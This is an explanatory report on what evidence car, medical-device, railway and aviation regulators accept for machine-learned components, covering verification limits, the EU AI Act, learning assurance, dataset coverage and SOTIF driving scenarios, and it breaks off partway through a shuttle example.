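# What regulators of cars, medical devices and railways accept as evidence for machine-learned components

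## Why learned components resist verification, and who decides what is enough

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a person wrote. Carmakers use learned components to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals use them to mark suspicious areas on scans, and railway companies want them to watch the track ahead of driverless trains. Developers build them in much the same way in each case. They collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters (also called weights), a very large set of numbers, until the outputs match the examples well enough. The finished component then applies those numbers to inputs it was not trained on.

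Regulators have to decide whether a product with a machine-learned component may go into use. For ordinary software they can rely on full verification, which means showing by review, tracing, testing or proof that the software meets all its requirements. Nobody knows how to do that for a component that interprets images of the open world, so regulators accept other evidence, which differs by sector.

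The documents also differ in legal force and are easy to confuse. Laws are binding, so a manufacturer that ignores an EU regulation or a US statute cannot lawfully sell its product. In guidance, an authority explains how it interprets the law and what it hopes to find in an application, but a manufacturer may take another approach if it can justify the choice. Committees of industry and technical experts write standards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, though in the EU a manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard gains a legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Research papers have no legal force, even if engineers cite them often.

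### How engineers verify ordinary safety software

The aviation standard DO-178C sets out one of the most detailed versions of the normal verification method. The railway software standard EN 50716 and the car standard ISO 26262 call for similar test evidence.

A high-level requirement for a train might be to apply the brakes if the speed exceeds the limit by more than 5 km/h. Engineers break this down into low-level requirements precise enough to program from, such as how often to read the speed sensor and which output to switch. A programmer then writes the code. Throughout, the team keeps trace links from every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and from every line back to a requirement. A line with no requirement is suspect. Reviewers read the requirements and the code for errors and contradictions.

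The team then has to show two kinds of test coverage. Requirements coverage means that there is a test for each requirement. Structural coverage means that the tests together exercise every statement in the code, every branch and, under the most demanding measure, every condition inside a branch. If some code never runs during the tests, either the tests have a gap or the program contains something that nobody asked for.

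How much of this a team must do depends on what a failure could cause. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety.

Conventional verification works because a person can compare the rules with what was intended. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a position paper from the French railway safety authority, states that a "classic" algorithm will produce the expected result if its rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. This inference fails for a learned component, because even when the code is correct, the result depends on parameter values that no designer set and can still be wrong.

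### The same steps applied to an obstacle detector

EPSF gives a simplified example in which a camera films the track in front of a train and a learned component assigns each image to a category: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, so mistaking one of these for another doesn't change its response. For smoke, it accelerates to the highest permitted speed, because a train that stops beside a lineside fire may catch fire. If the output is "no obstacle", the train carries on. EPSF points out that "no obstacle" and "smoke" are the two outputs that matter most for safety, because if either is wrong, the train keeps moving towards whatever is on the track.

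*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reviews the DO-178C objectives and identifies three problems, named after traceability, coverage and verification. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) applies the same three to railways. All three occur in the obstacle detector.

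**Traceability.** "Report a person on the track" is a good high-level requirement, but there is nothing below it to link it to. The detector's behaviour lies in its weights, perhaps millions of them, and an engineer cannot identify the ones that implement "person" as opposed to "tree" because most weights play some part in most answers. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map weight values to functions and conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives.

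**Coverage.** Such a detector is usually a neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W, adds constants b and applies a fixed function f, then passes the result, f(Wx + b), to the next layer. The code has hardly any branches, and every image takes the same path through it. One photograph of empty track can therefore run all of the code, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single random input reached 100% code coverage. The team would pass the structural test after one picture and learn almost nothing. Nor can the team confirm requirements coverage, because nobody can list the detailed requirements that the weights express and check that each has a test.

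**Verification.** The detector's parameter file contains columns of decimals, and a reviewer cannot tell by reading them whether they are accurate or consistent with one another. Tests on labelled images can replace part of the review, which is why Thomas and Conrad call the verification objectives "at least partially achievable". Verification is the least difficult of the three problems, and most of the evidence that regulators now accept comes from work on it.

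A developer could try to avoid the difficulty by treating the weights as a configuration file. DO-178C allows such files, but the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. This is feasible for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

Their own, narrower solution is to train the network before the software process begins and give it to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, one step above "no safety effect", so the network's opacity breaks no rule. The argument is sound, but it depends on how little level D requires, and a detector that determines whether a train brakes for a person would need to meet a much stricter level.

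*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a later case study aimed at the higher level C, treats the image data sets as requirements. A software tool links each item of data to a written data requirement, and reviewers check a sample of the links. Thomas and Conrad favour a related idea that starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as speed, light and weather, in which an automated system is meant to work. Engineers would divide the ODD into many small pieces, for example "adult beside straight track, dusk, light rain", and check for each piece that the training data represent it and that the detector performs well enough there. This would restore much of the tracing and requirements coverage but not structural coverage, for which they find no generally accepted method. They estimate that such measures might bring a single learned component to the lowest grade in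 the rail and car standards, or perhaps to an initial safety integrity level (SIL), the scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. These are research proposals, and no railway authority has to accept them.

### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Formal verification is a stronger tool than testing. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. Until recently this took years of expert work for a single piece of software, and hardly anyone outside a few specialised fields could afford it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to lower the cost, reasoning that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense as long as a small, trustworthy checker rejects every invalid proof.

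*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled machine. Within those limits, they show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

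This is very good news for the ordinary software in a car or a train, and regulators will probably come to expect more of it. The program that runs the obstacle detector is ordinary software too, and engineers could prove that its multiplications never crash, because they can specify "does not crash" completely. To prove that the detector is right, they would first need an equally complete definition of "a person on the track" in terms of pixel values.

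Nobody has a precise rule for which images show a person. It would have to include a child crouching between the rails, a worker half hidden by a signal post and a figure under an umbrella in low sun, but exclude a poster, a shadow and a coat on a fence. Developers train a component on examples because they cannot write this rule. Thomas and Conrad say that the training data for such tasks define the task implicitly, and that this definition can be ambiguous, biased or incomplete. Provers can still establish narrower, useful facts about a network, for instance that slightly brightening one particular photograph never changes the answer, but that proof applies only to that photograph.

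EPSF describes the difficulty in terms of a boundary within the set of all images a train camera could produce. The true boundary separates images that show a "track clear" signal from the rest, but its position is unknown. A trained model has its own boundary, which EPSF says can differ from the true one for three reasons: the chosen type of model may be unable to follow the true boundary, the training images may leave out situations that occur in service, and training may settle on parameter values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Checking the code would not reveal these problems, because none of them is a programming error.

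In the car industry, this sort of harm falls under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog, even though its hardware and software have no faults, is a SOTIF problem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, brings the idea into binding law. It separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any fault in the system, and gives a false or missed detection as an example of such a hazard.

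### Who decides, when, and by what test

If no one can show that a component is correct, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Ideally, they set an acceptance criterion in advance, meaning a level of safety or performance that the evidence must show. The five regimes below assign that decision to different parties.

| Sector and place | Who decides | When | Legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
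| Cars, EU | National approval authority, often relying on a technical service | Before sale, for each vehicle type | For automated driving: no unreasonable risk, judged against manual driving |
| Cars, US | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles; the federal regulator can act later | Certification before sale, enforcement after it | Compliance with federal standards; no defect that poses an unreasonable risk |
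| Medical devices, US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Before sale, except for most low-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to a marketed device |
| Medical devices, EU | Notified body, a private or public assessor that the state designates | Before sale, except for most low-risk devices | Conformity with the law's safety and performance requirements; benefits outweigh risks |
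| Rail, EU | Safety authority, with a report from an independent assessor | Before service, for the whole vehicle or installation | Every identified risk acceptable under one of three principles |

In Europe, a car with an automated driving system needs type approval. The manufacturer submits a file, and the approval authority or its technical service assesses the system against the technical specifications in Regulation 2022/1426. According to the preamble, these systems are so complex that the manufacturer must supplement the performance tests with documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. The original 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, defines "unreasonable risk" as a level of risk for occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services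 and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). This definition makes manual driving the benchmark but gives no figure for how safe manual driving is.

American law also uses the words "unreasonable risk", but without that comparison and in a very different procedure. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicles comply with the federal motor vehicle safety standards and then sells them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles beforehand, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. The authorities therefore tend to examine a company's evidence closely only after something has gone wrong. International rules do not change this by themselves, because a country that is party to the agreement behind a global technical regulation must still take the regulation through its own national process, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations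 Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

Medical regulators start from a device's intended use, which is the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which it is authorised. A network offered for sorting chest X-rays into a reading order needs different evidence from the same network offered for diagnosing pneumonia. The intended use gives medical regulators a fairly narrow question to settle with the evidence, whereas road and railway regulators have to derive one from an ODD. The FDA also has a shorter route, in which the manufacturer compares its product with a device already on the market to show that the two are equivalent.

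Railway law is the most explicit about how to call a risk acceptable. Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 offers three principles:

- **Codes of practice.** The applicant follows recognised rules, chiefly regulations and standards, and their fulfilment counts as sufficient.
- **A similar reference system.** The applicant compares the new system with one that has proved acceptably safe in use under the same conditions.
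- **Explicit risk estimation.** The applicant works out how often each hazard could occur and how bad the result would be, and shows that the risk is low enough.

Thomas and Conrad try all three principles on an obstacle detector for driverless trains. They find no generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical learned components, in rail or any other industry. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, is a start on one for cars. Driverless metros are of limited use as a reference system because they run in a protected environment, while a main line has level crossings, footpaths and cattle. Engineers are also discussing the human train driver as the reference, but are finding a driver's performance hard to quantify. That leaves explicit estimation, which requires the number that is hard to obtain for a learned component. EPSF notes that applicants increasingly use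 this principle as new technologies arrive.

If the failure of a technical function could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, the risk is low enough under the regulation once the applicant has shown a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous running. For "critical" accidents, a less serious class, the figure is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An applicant may use a weaker target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. These rules rest on the principle of non-regression, which means that a new system must not make the railway less safe.

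These figures apply to functions of the train, and the authority approves the whole vehicle or installation, never a learned component separately. According to EPSF, the system description may treat the component as a black box if the applicant can assign an error probability to each of its relevant outputs and include that probability in the safety demonstration for the whole system. An independent third party must check the work. The paper lists how to determine such a probability among its open questions, and its foreword states that the authority has no expertise in machine learning. When the paper appeared in October 2023, the French rules contained no requirements on machine learning.

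### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers all three sectors but affects them differently. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. How the Act applies to a high-risk system depends on which half of the list contains the relevant product law.

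Medical devices are listed in Section A of the EU AI Act's annex, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to them directly, in addition to device law. Cars and trains are listed in Section B, as the annex reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows, and almost none of the Act applies to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors. *Article 106* imposes this duty for new railway rules on AI safety components, and neighbouring articles do the same for cars. The Act will therefore affect carmakers and train builders only through later changes to vehicle and railway law, and the phrase "take into account" gives the Commission considerable discretion over those changes.

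The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", kept this division when it amended the Act in July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices where they were. For devices it changed mainly the timetable and the paperwork:

- The high-risk demands will apply from 2 August 2028. A device type already on the market by then stays outside them until its design changes significantly.
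- The notified body will check the AI demands within the ordinary device assessment, so there is no separate AI approval.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where AI Act duties can fall away because product law already gives equal or better protection.

The amendment also tightened the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An obstacle detector qualifies on either ground, but software that only makes a journey more comfortable does not.

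Even this may not last for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law, which the European Parliament (2025) summarises as an effort to reduce the burden on manufacturers. One clause would move devices to Section B as well. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk demands would then cease to apply by default, and would return only where a later Commission act made specific ones applicable. The industry had hoped to settle the matter in the Omnibus. According to the trade body MedTech Europe, Parliament supported folding the AI rules into sector law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets in parallel and prevailed. The revision is the next chance to reopen the question. According to a progress report from the Council of the European Union (2026),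 Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, more than a year before the high-risk demands would first apply to any device.

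## Records of the data and the training

Engineers cannot trace a weight in a learned component back to a requirement, but they can record how the weight got its value: which images they trained on, who labelled them, what settings the training algorithm used, and why the team chose this model over the others. These records matter because EPSF expects an applicant to demonstrate that the learning phase was sound.

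Aviation has worked out in the most detail how to record data and training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned, recorded activities meant to show that the data, training and testing were sound enough for the component's use. EASA has no authority over cars, medical devices or trains, but the documents in those sectors cover much the same steps, usually more briefly.

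### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA describes learning assurance in a concept paper of March 2024, which applies to systems that assist a person or work alongside one. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down one side from requirements to code and up the other through the tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the team builds and checks twice, first a trained model on the developer's computers and then the version that runs on the aircraft. One of the paper's use cases is a camera system that guides a landing.

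The team starts with a written plan and requirements for the learned component, including how well it must perform and how it should detect inputs unlike those it was designed for. The team then describes the component's ODD as a list of parameters with ranges. Some parameters come from the aircraft's operating conditions, such as weather and time of day. Others matter only to the camera, such as contrast or the blur that vibration causes. The component's ranges may be narrower than the aircraft's. If the model performs badly in heavy rain, the team can leave heavy rain out of the ODD, but the aircraft then needs another form of guidance in that weather.

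The data requirements then specify the accuracy and resolution of the images, the rules for labelling, and the protection against corruption in storage. The team must be able to trace each item from its origin through every later stage. If it buys images or takes them from an open source, it must explain how the supplier handled them.

Data management puts these requirements into practice. The team collects images across the ODD, labels them, cleans them and divides them into training, validation and test sets. The training algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set. The team compares settings on the validation set and keeps the test set for checking the result. Cleaning can damage the data, for instance when someone deletes images of rare weather as outliers, so EASA expects a check against the data requirements after every transformation. The team may fill gaps in the data with synthetic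 images.

For the training, the team records the type of model, the algorithm, the settings and the software environment. It also states how far performance may fall between the training data and new data, a limit known as a generalisation bound.

The team then checks the trained model on the test set. An average score is not enough, so it also checks the model's stability (a small change in the image should not cause a large change in the answer) and its behaviour at the edges of the ODD.

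A model that has passed these checks may still be too large for an aircraft computer. Developers often shrink it by storing each weight with fewer digits, which can change its answers in borderline cases. They therefore document the conversion and repeat the tests on the converted model. For trains, EPSF similarly requires the hardware in service to match the hardware used for the validation tests, though it may differ from the hardware used for training.

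The last step is an independent check of the data, which confirms that the team used each data set for its proper purpose and that the model reached the promised performance. EASA places this check late because some faults in a data set show up only after the finished model has run on it.

These expectations are stricter when a failure could cause more harm. EASA would consider allowing some overlap between the training and test data for a component of low criticality, but it expects strict independence for a critical one.

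### From concept paper to regulation

EASA's concept paper is not binding, but on 10 November 2025 the agency began to turn it into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Section B of the Act's annex lists aviation law along with vehicle and railway law, so the proposal is an early example of what a sector regulator may do when it has to take those requirements into account.

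EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define the operational domain of each system, show that their training, validation and test data represent that domain, and keep the data sets independent and traceable. It said that safety-related systems could not continue learning in service, and that it would initially limit how critical a function an AI system may perform.

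The consultation closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would connect the general specifications with the existing rules for each branch of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) listed this proposal for 2026, but it was still outstanding in September.

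In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which would extend the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to operations with no person present. A regulator that copied learning assurance now would therefore be relying on guidance that is still being revised.

### A road-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The nearest equivalent for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a voluntary specification that adapts the car industry's standards on functional safety and SOTIF to AI. It sets out a life cycle that runs from safety requirements, through the choice of technology, data, testing and safety analysis, to measures during operation. Data sets have their own life cycle within this one, which includes an analysis of how gaps or wrong labels could lead to harm.

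ISO states in the document's introduction that it cannot give detailed process or product requirements that would bring residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) down to an acceptable level, because uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too fast. It instead offers principles for building a separate safety argument for each project, so a carmaker that follows every clause still has to show that its own system is safe enough.

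Hawkins (2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The example is a component that finds road signs in images from a car's camera.

The example starts with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. A car films each sign many times as it approaches, so the team can turn that number into a requirement for single frames. The component must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must also keep false detections below a limit and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

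None of these is convenient for training a model, so the team uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted box overlaps the real sign. The score must be at least 0.90. Hawkins notes that the team has to justify this threshold against all three safety requirements. This step is a weak point, because in a combined score good performance in one respect can make up for poor performance in another.

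The score must also hold across four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, three for ambient light, three for how much of the sign is hidden and three for damage to the sign. The team derives its data requirements from this. The images must resemble those from the car's camera and show signs found on UK roads. Labellers must draw each box around the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. The data must include an equal number of samples of each type of sign and every viable combination of conditions.

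The available images, about 52,000 in 43 classes of sign, were taken on German roads with a different camera. The team removed the signs that do not exist in the UK and argued that the two cameras perform comparably. It merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team made synthetic ones and checked a random sample.

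Training started from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the two driving tasks, and it saves a great deal of computing. Reusing the weights also makes the new component's behaviour depend partly on the truck network's training data, so an assessor would need the records of that data as well.

The team trained many candidate models, chose one and recorded why. People outside the development team then assembled the verification data, with extra images from the extremes of each range. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 in simulated fog up to 0.5 on the haze scale. If the operational design domain includes thicker fog than that, the developer has to improve the model or restrict the system to lighter fog.

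Records of the training data restore part of the traceability that learned components lack. Nobody can say which weights recognise a stop sign in fog, but an assessor can trace a limit on missed signs to a requirement for foggy images, and from there to the images themselves.

### Counting coverage

Calling a data set "representative" can mean two things, which EASA names separately. EASA calls a data set complete if it has examples from every part of the ODD, and representative if the examples also occur in the right proportions and the team sampled them independently.

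One method EASA gives for judging completeness is to cut the range of each parameter into intervals. The result is a grid of small cells, and the team counts the examples in each. Hawkins's list of conditions makes it possible to work out what this involves:

- The conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.
- With 43 classes of sign, there are 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 cells.
- The 52,000 images could fill at most 70% of the cells, even if no two fell into the same one.
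- Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing. These 10,400 images could reach at most 14% of the cells.

Some combinations cannot occur, and the data requirement covers only viable ones. If half of all combinations are excluded, 37,152 cells remain with an average of 1.4 images each, too few to estimate an error rate. Thirty images per cell would take about 1.1 million images. Real images also cluster in ordinary weather, so the actual gaps would be larger than these averages suggest.

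A developer can make coverage look better by using bigger cells. If the team records only whether each of the six conditions is normal or abnormal, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations and 2,752 cells, with an average of 19 images in each. The highest possible coverage then rises from 70% to 100% with no new images. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the developer explains the choice of cells.

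Covering pairs of conditions is a compromise that is easier to defend. The six conditions produce 183 pairs of values, such as "dense fog and a half-hidden sign", or 7,869 when each pair is counted separately for every sign class. Every image contains 15 pairs, so 52,000 images supply an average of about 99 examples of each of the 7,869. But some failures need three conditions at once, and counting pairs would not show whether such a combination was missing. Hawkins's verification data include fog, a partly hidden sign and low light together, because domain experts singled out such combinations as especially hard.

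A grid can reveal gaps only in the conditions it includes. German traffic drives on the right and British traffic on the left, so most signs in the German photographs stand on the opposite side of the road from those the car will meet. The six conditions do not include side of the road, so even a table with every cell full would not show whether the detector can cope with the difference.

EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. It cites a European research project, MLEAP, which found that judging a data set's completeness takes several methods and a lot of expert work in each case. One method compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them, so that reviewers can look for clusters and empty areas. Another uses a program to estimate whether a data set comes from the intended domain. These methods can reveal gaps that nobody had named,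 but someone still has to decide whether a gap matters. In 2025 the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, presented the UN with a proposed framework for assessing data sets.

Completeness and correct proportions also conflict. Let pᵢ be the share of driving in cell i, and eᵢ the component's error rate there. The error rate on the road is the sum of pᵢ × eᵢ over all the cells. Suppose that dense fog makes up 1% of driving and that the component is wrong 30% of the time in fog and 1% of the time otherwise. Its error rate on the road is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.3%. A test set with equal numbers of foggy and clear images would give 15.5%, far above the true rate. A test set in true proportions would give about the right average, but only about ten in every 1,000 images would show fog, so the team could easily overlook the dangerous error rate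 in fog.

Developers therefore need enough images in each important cell to measure eᵢ, and separate records of real traffic to estimate pᵢ. Hawkins similarly says that development data should be balanced between classes of sign, but that verification data should not be balanced in the same way.

### Keeping the test data independent

A test measures performance on new cases only if the test data did not influence the model, even indirectly. Suppose a team trains 100 models, each of which is right 95% of the time, and tests them on 1,000 images. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and if their errors are unrelated, the best score will be close to 96.7%. The team picks that model and reports 96.7%, although its true accuracy is 95%. To avoid this, Hawkins's team uses one set of images to choose among the candidates and another, from different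 people, to verify the chosen model.

Near-duplicates are harder to notice. A camera takes many pictures of one sign as the car approaches, and Hawkins sets aside a fifth of the images in each class. If a team splits individual images at random in this way, pictures of the same physical sign can end up in both the training and test sets. The model is then tested on images nearly the same as ones it was trained on. Splitting by sign, or better by journey, avoids this.

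Medical developers face the same problem because scans of one patient look alike, as do scans from one hospital's machine. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator MHRA published ten guiding principles called *Good Machine Learning Practice*. One of them calls for training and test data to be independent of each other and names the patient, data acquisition and the site as possible sources of dependence. In 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which these authorities work together, issued its own version of the principles.

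The other principles on data follow from the intended use. Study participants and data sets should represent the intended patient population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Developers should use the best available methods to establish the correct answer for each case and should understand the limits of that answer. Establishing the correct answer is harder in medicine than on the road, because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a stop sign, but two radiologists may disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray. A network trained on one radiologist's opinions also learns that radiologist's mistakes.

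The principles are not binding and are far less detailed than EASA's paper. They include no method for counting coverage and no threshold. Medical regulators can accept this more easily than an aviation authority could, because they can ask for results from actual patients.

### What a railway applicant would have to describe

European railways have nothing as developed as EASA's framework. EPSF describes its 2023 note as an initial collection of thoughts and a statement of its own position only. But the note includes a list of what an authorisation file should contain, which closely resembles learning assurance.

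The applicant would describe the model's architecture and why it was chosen. It would explain how the model was trained, what the team did to get the best result, and why the training data represent the intended scope of use. For validation, the applicant would have to justify its performance measure and explain how the validation data relate to the training data. EPSF also asks how the applicant will know when the training is out of date, for example because the railway has introduced a signal gantry that is not in any of the training images. The file must also describe how the project double-checks its work.

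These descriptions serve EPSF's requirement R1. For a stated scope of use, the applicant must be able to work out how accurate each of the subsystem's outputs is, and to prove it. "Accuracy" includes time here, so a correct answer that arrives too late counts as wrong. EPSF then lists seven questions that it cannot yet answer itself:

1. How can an applicant demonstrate that the training data represent the real conditions of use?
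2. How can it design the model so as to show that it suits the task?
3. How can it show that the training reached the best possible result, and does certification need that?
4. How many tests make the measured accuracy statistically meaningful for the safety target?
5. Does the programming language affect safety?
6. Should the hardware be protected, for instance by three computers of which two must agree?
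7. Can anyone monitor in service whether the subsystem is still fit for its use?

The fifth and sixth questions concern ordinary engineering. The third may be less important than it looks, because a model can be safe enough without being optimal, and even an optimal model can be too weak for the job. The first and fourth are the hard ones, and R1 depends on them. EPSF says some of its requirements already seem achievable, while others probably need more research. Its further requirements, on monitoring and replaying incidents, cover the period after approval.

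EN 50128, the 2011 railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, does not forbid AI, although some writers say that the railway software standards do. One of its tables lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4, but under the standard a team may still use such a technique if it documents its reasons. The entry also concerns software that reacts to faults in a running system, which is a different task from recognising objects in images.

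The real obstacle is still the ordinary demand for tracing and structural coverage, which EN 50716 has not removed.

### From a sound process to a safe product

All these documents rely on the inference that a component is more likely to be safe if its developer handled the data and the training properly. The aviation industry has long applied the same reasoning to ordinary software. DO-178C sets out what a team must do at each level of criticality, and nobody derives a failure rate for the program from it. This has worked well in aviation, but the evidence for it is decades of service experience with software built by that process, and learned components have no comparable record.

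The same process can also produce different products. Hawkins's team trained many distinct models from the same data, and only some of them met the requirements. Records of the data and training would have looked much the same for all of them. Defenders of learning assurance can fairly answer that EASA's framework includes tests of the finished model, so it never relies on process alone. But the assurance then depends largely on those tests, and the records have the more limited use of showing that the test results are valid.

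The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said in a statement to Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation. Good records only partly meet this objection, since a perfectly documented network can remain unintelligible, but they do help after a failure. If a detector misses a worker in a yellow coat, investigators can use the records to find out how many yellow coats were in the training data and how the labellers marked them, even if they cannot interpret the weights.

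Another problem is that the manufacturer writes the records. A team under pressure can report the split of the data that gave the best score, or choose its statistical test after seeing the data. To address the second case, EASA asks developers in its guidance to set the requirements for a test of representativeness before selecting the test. An assessor can also draw its own sample of labels, or keep a test set that the developer has never seen. These checks cost money and require an authority or assessor with the right skills. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that each authority work out what expertise and access it needs, what it can review directly and what may require independent assessment.

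Records of the data and training support rejecting a safety claim much more strongly than accepting one. If they show that a pedestrian detector's training data contain no night images, or that its test images leaked into the training, an assessor can reject the claim without running the component. Complete and honest records remove those reasons for doubt, but they cannot supply the figure that R1 requires for each output. ISO is therefore right, on present knowledge, to refuse to list a sufficient set of process requirements, and a regulator that accepted a well-kept file as proof of low risk would be going further than ISO does.

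## Driving scenarios and simulation

Developers test how a vehicle behaves in scenarios, which are short, described sequences of traffic, such as a cyclist passing on the right while the car turns right. These tests are needed because a record that the training data includes foggy images doesn't show what the car does when someone steps out of the fog. The car industry's main method for choosing scenarios and learning from them is ISO 21448, the voluntary standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard also has some weight in binding law, because the European Commission requires assessors of automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 to be competent in an earlier edition.

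### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard divides all the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The team has evidence that the car copes | The team knows that the car could cause harm |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has considered the scenario | The car could cause harm, and nobody has considered the scenario |

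The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion.

A scenario is hazardous because the system has a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a weakness in performance. For instance, the specification may omit what the car should do at a flooded underpass, or a camera may be unable to pick out a dark shape against glare. An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a specific feature of a scenario, called a triggering condition, exposes it. Low sun, for example, is a triggering condition that can lead to hazardous behaviour such as late braking. Engineers distinguish the condition from the insufficiency because they cannot change the sun, but they can change the camera, the speed or the ODD.

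The work goes round in a loop:

1. The team describes the function, its ODD and its known limits.
2. It lists hazardous behaviours, such as braking late or braking for no reason, judges how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could prevent it, and sets acceptance criteria.
3. It looks for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. It improves the design or narrows the ODD.
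5. It tests the scenarios it knows to be hazardous.
6. It explores, on the road and in simulation, for hazardous scenarios it does not know.
7. It decides whether the residual risk is low enough for release, and then keeps watching the vehicles in service.

A new problem at any step sends the team back to an earlier one.

Design changes shrink the area of known hazardous scenarios. Exploration moves scenarios from the unknown hazardous area into the known one, so a good test campaign often makes the list of known problems longer. This is progress, but if the list keeps growing at the same pace, that suggests many problems are still undiscovered.

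### Low sun and a dark coat

Suppose an automated shuttle drives through a town at up to 50 km/h and uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The numbers are invented. On an ordinary day, the detector finds a pedestrian 60 metres away. The shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it stops from 50 km/h in about 21 metres.

During the analysis, an engineer points out that the camera will sometimes face a low sun, which washes out the contrast the detector relies on. The team puts a dummy in a dark coat on a test track at sunrise, and the detector doesn't find it until the shuttle is 15 metres away. The shuttle covers 7 of those metres before it starts to brake, and hits the dummy at 32 km/h.

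The scenario is now known and hazardous. The team could exclude low sun from the ODD, but then the shuttle would stand still on winter mornings when people want to go to work. It could add a radar, which glare does not affect. Slowing down is the cheapest change, so the team adds a glare sensor that limits the speed to 40 km/h, from which the shuttle can stop in just over 14 metres.

It then simulates thousands of variations in the sun's height and direction, the darkness of the coat, the walking speed and the wetness of the road, and repeats the worst dozen on the track. The shuttle stops in time except when the sun suddenly appears from behind a building, in which case it is still travelling at 50 km/h when the dummy steps out.

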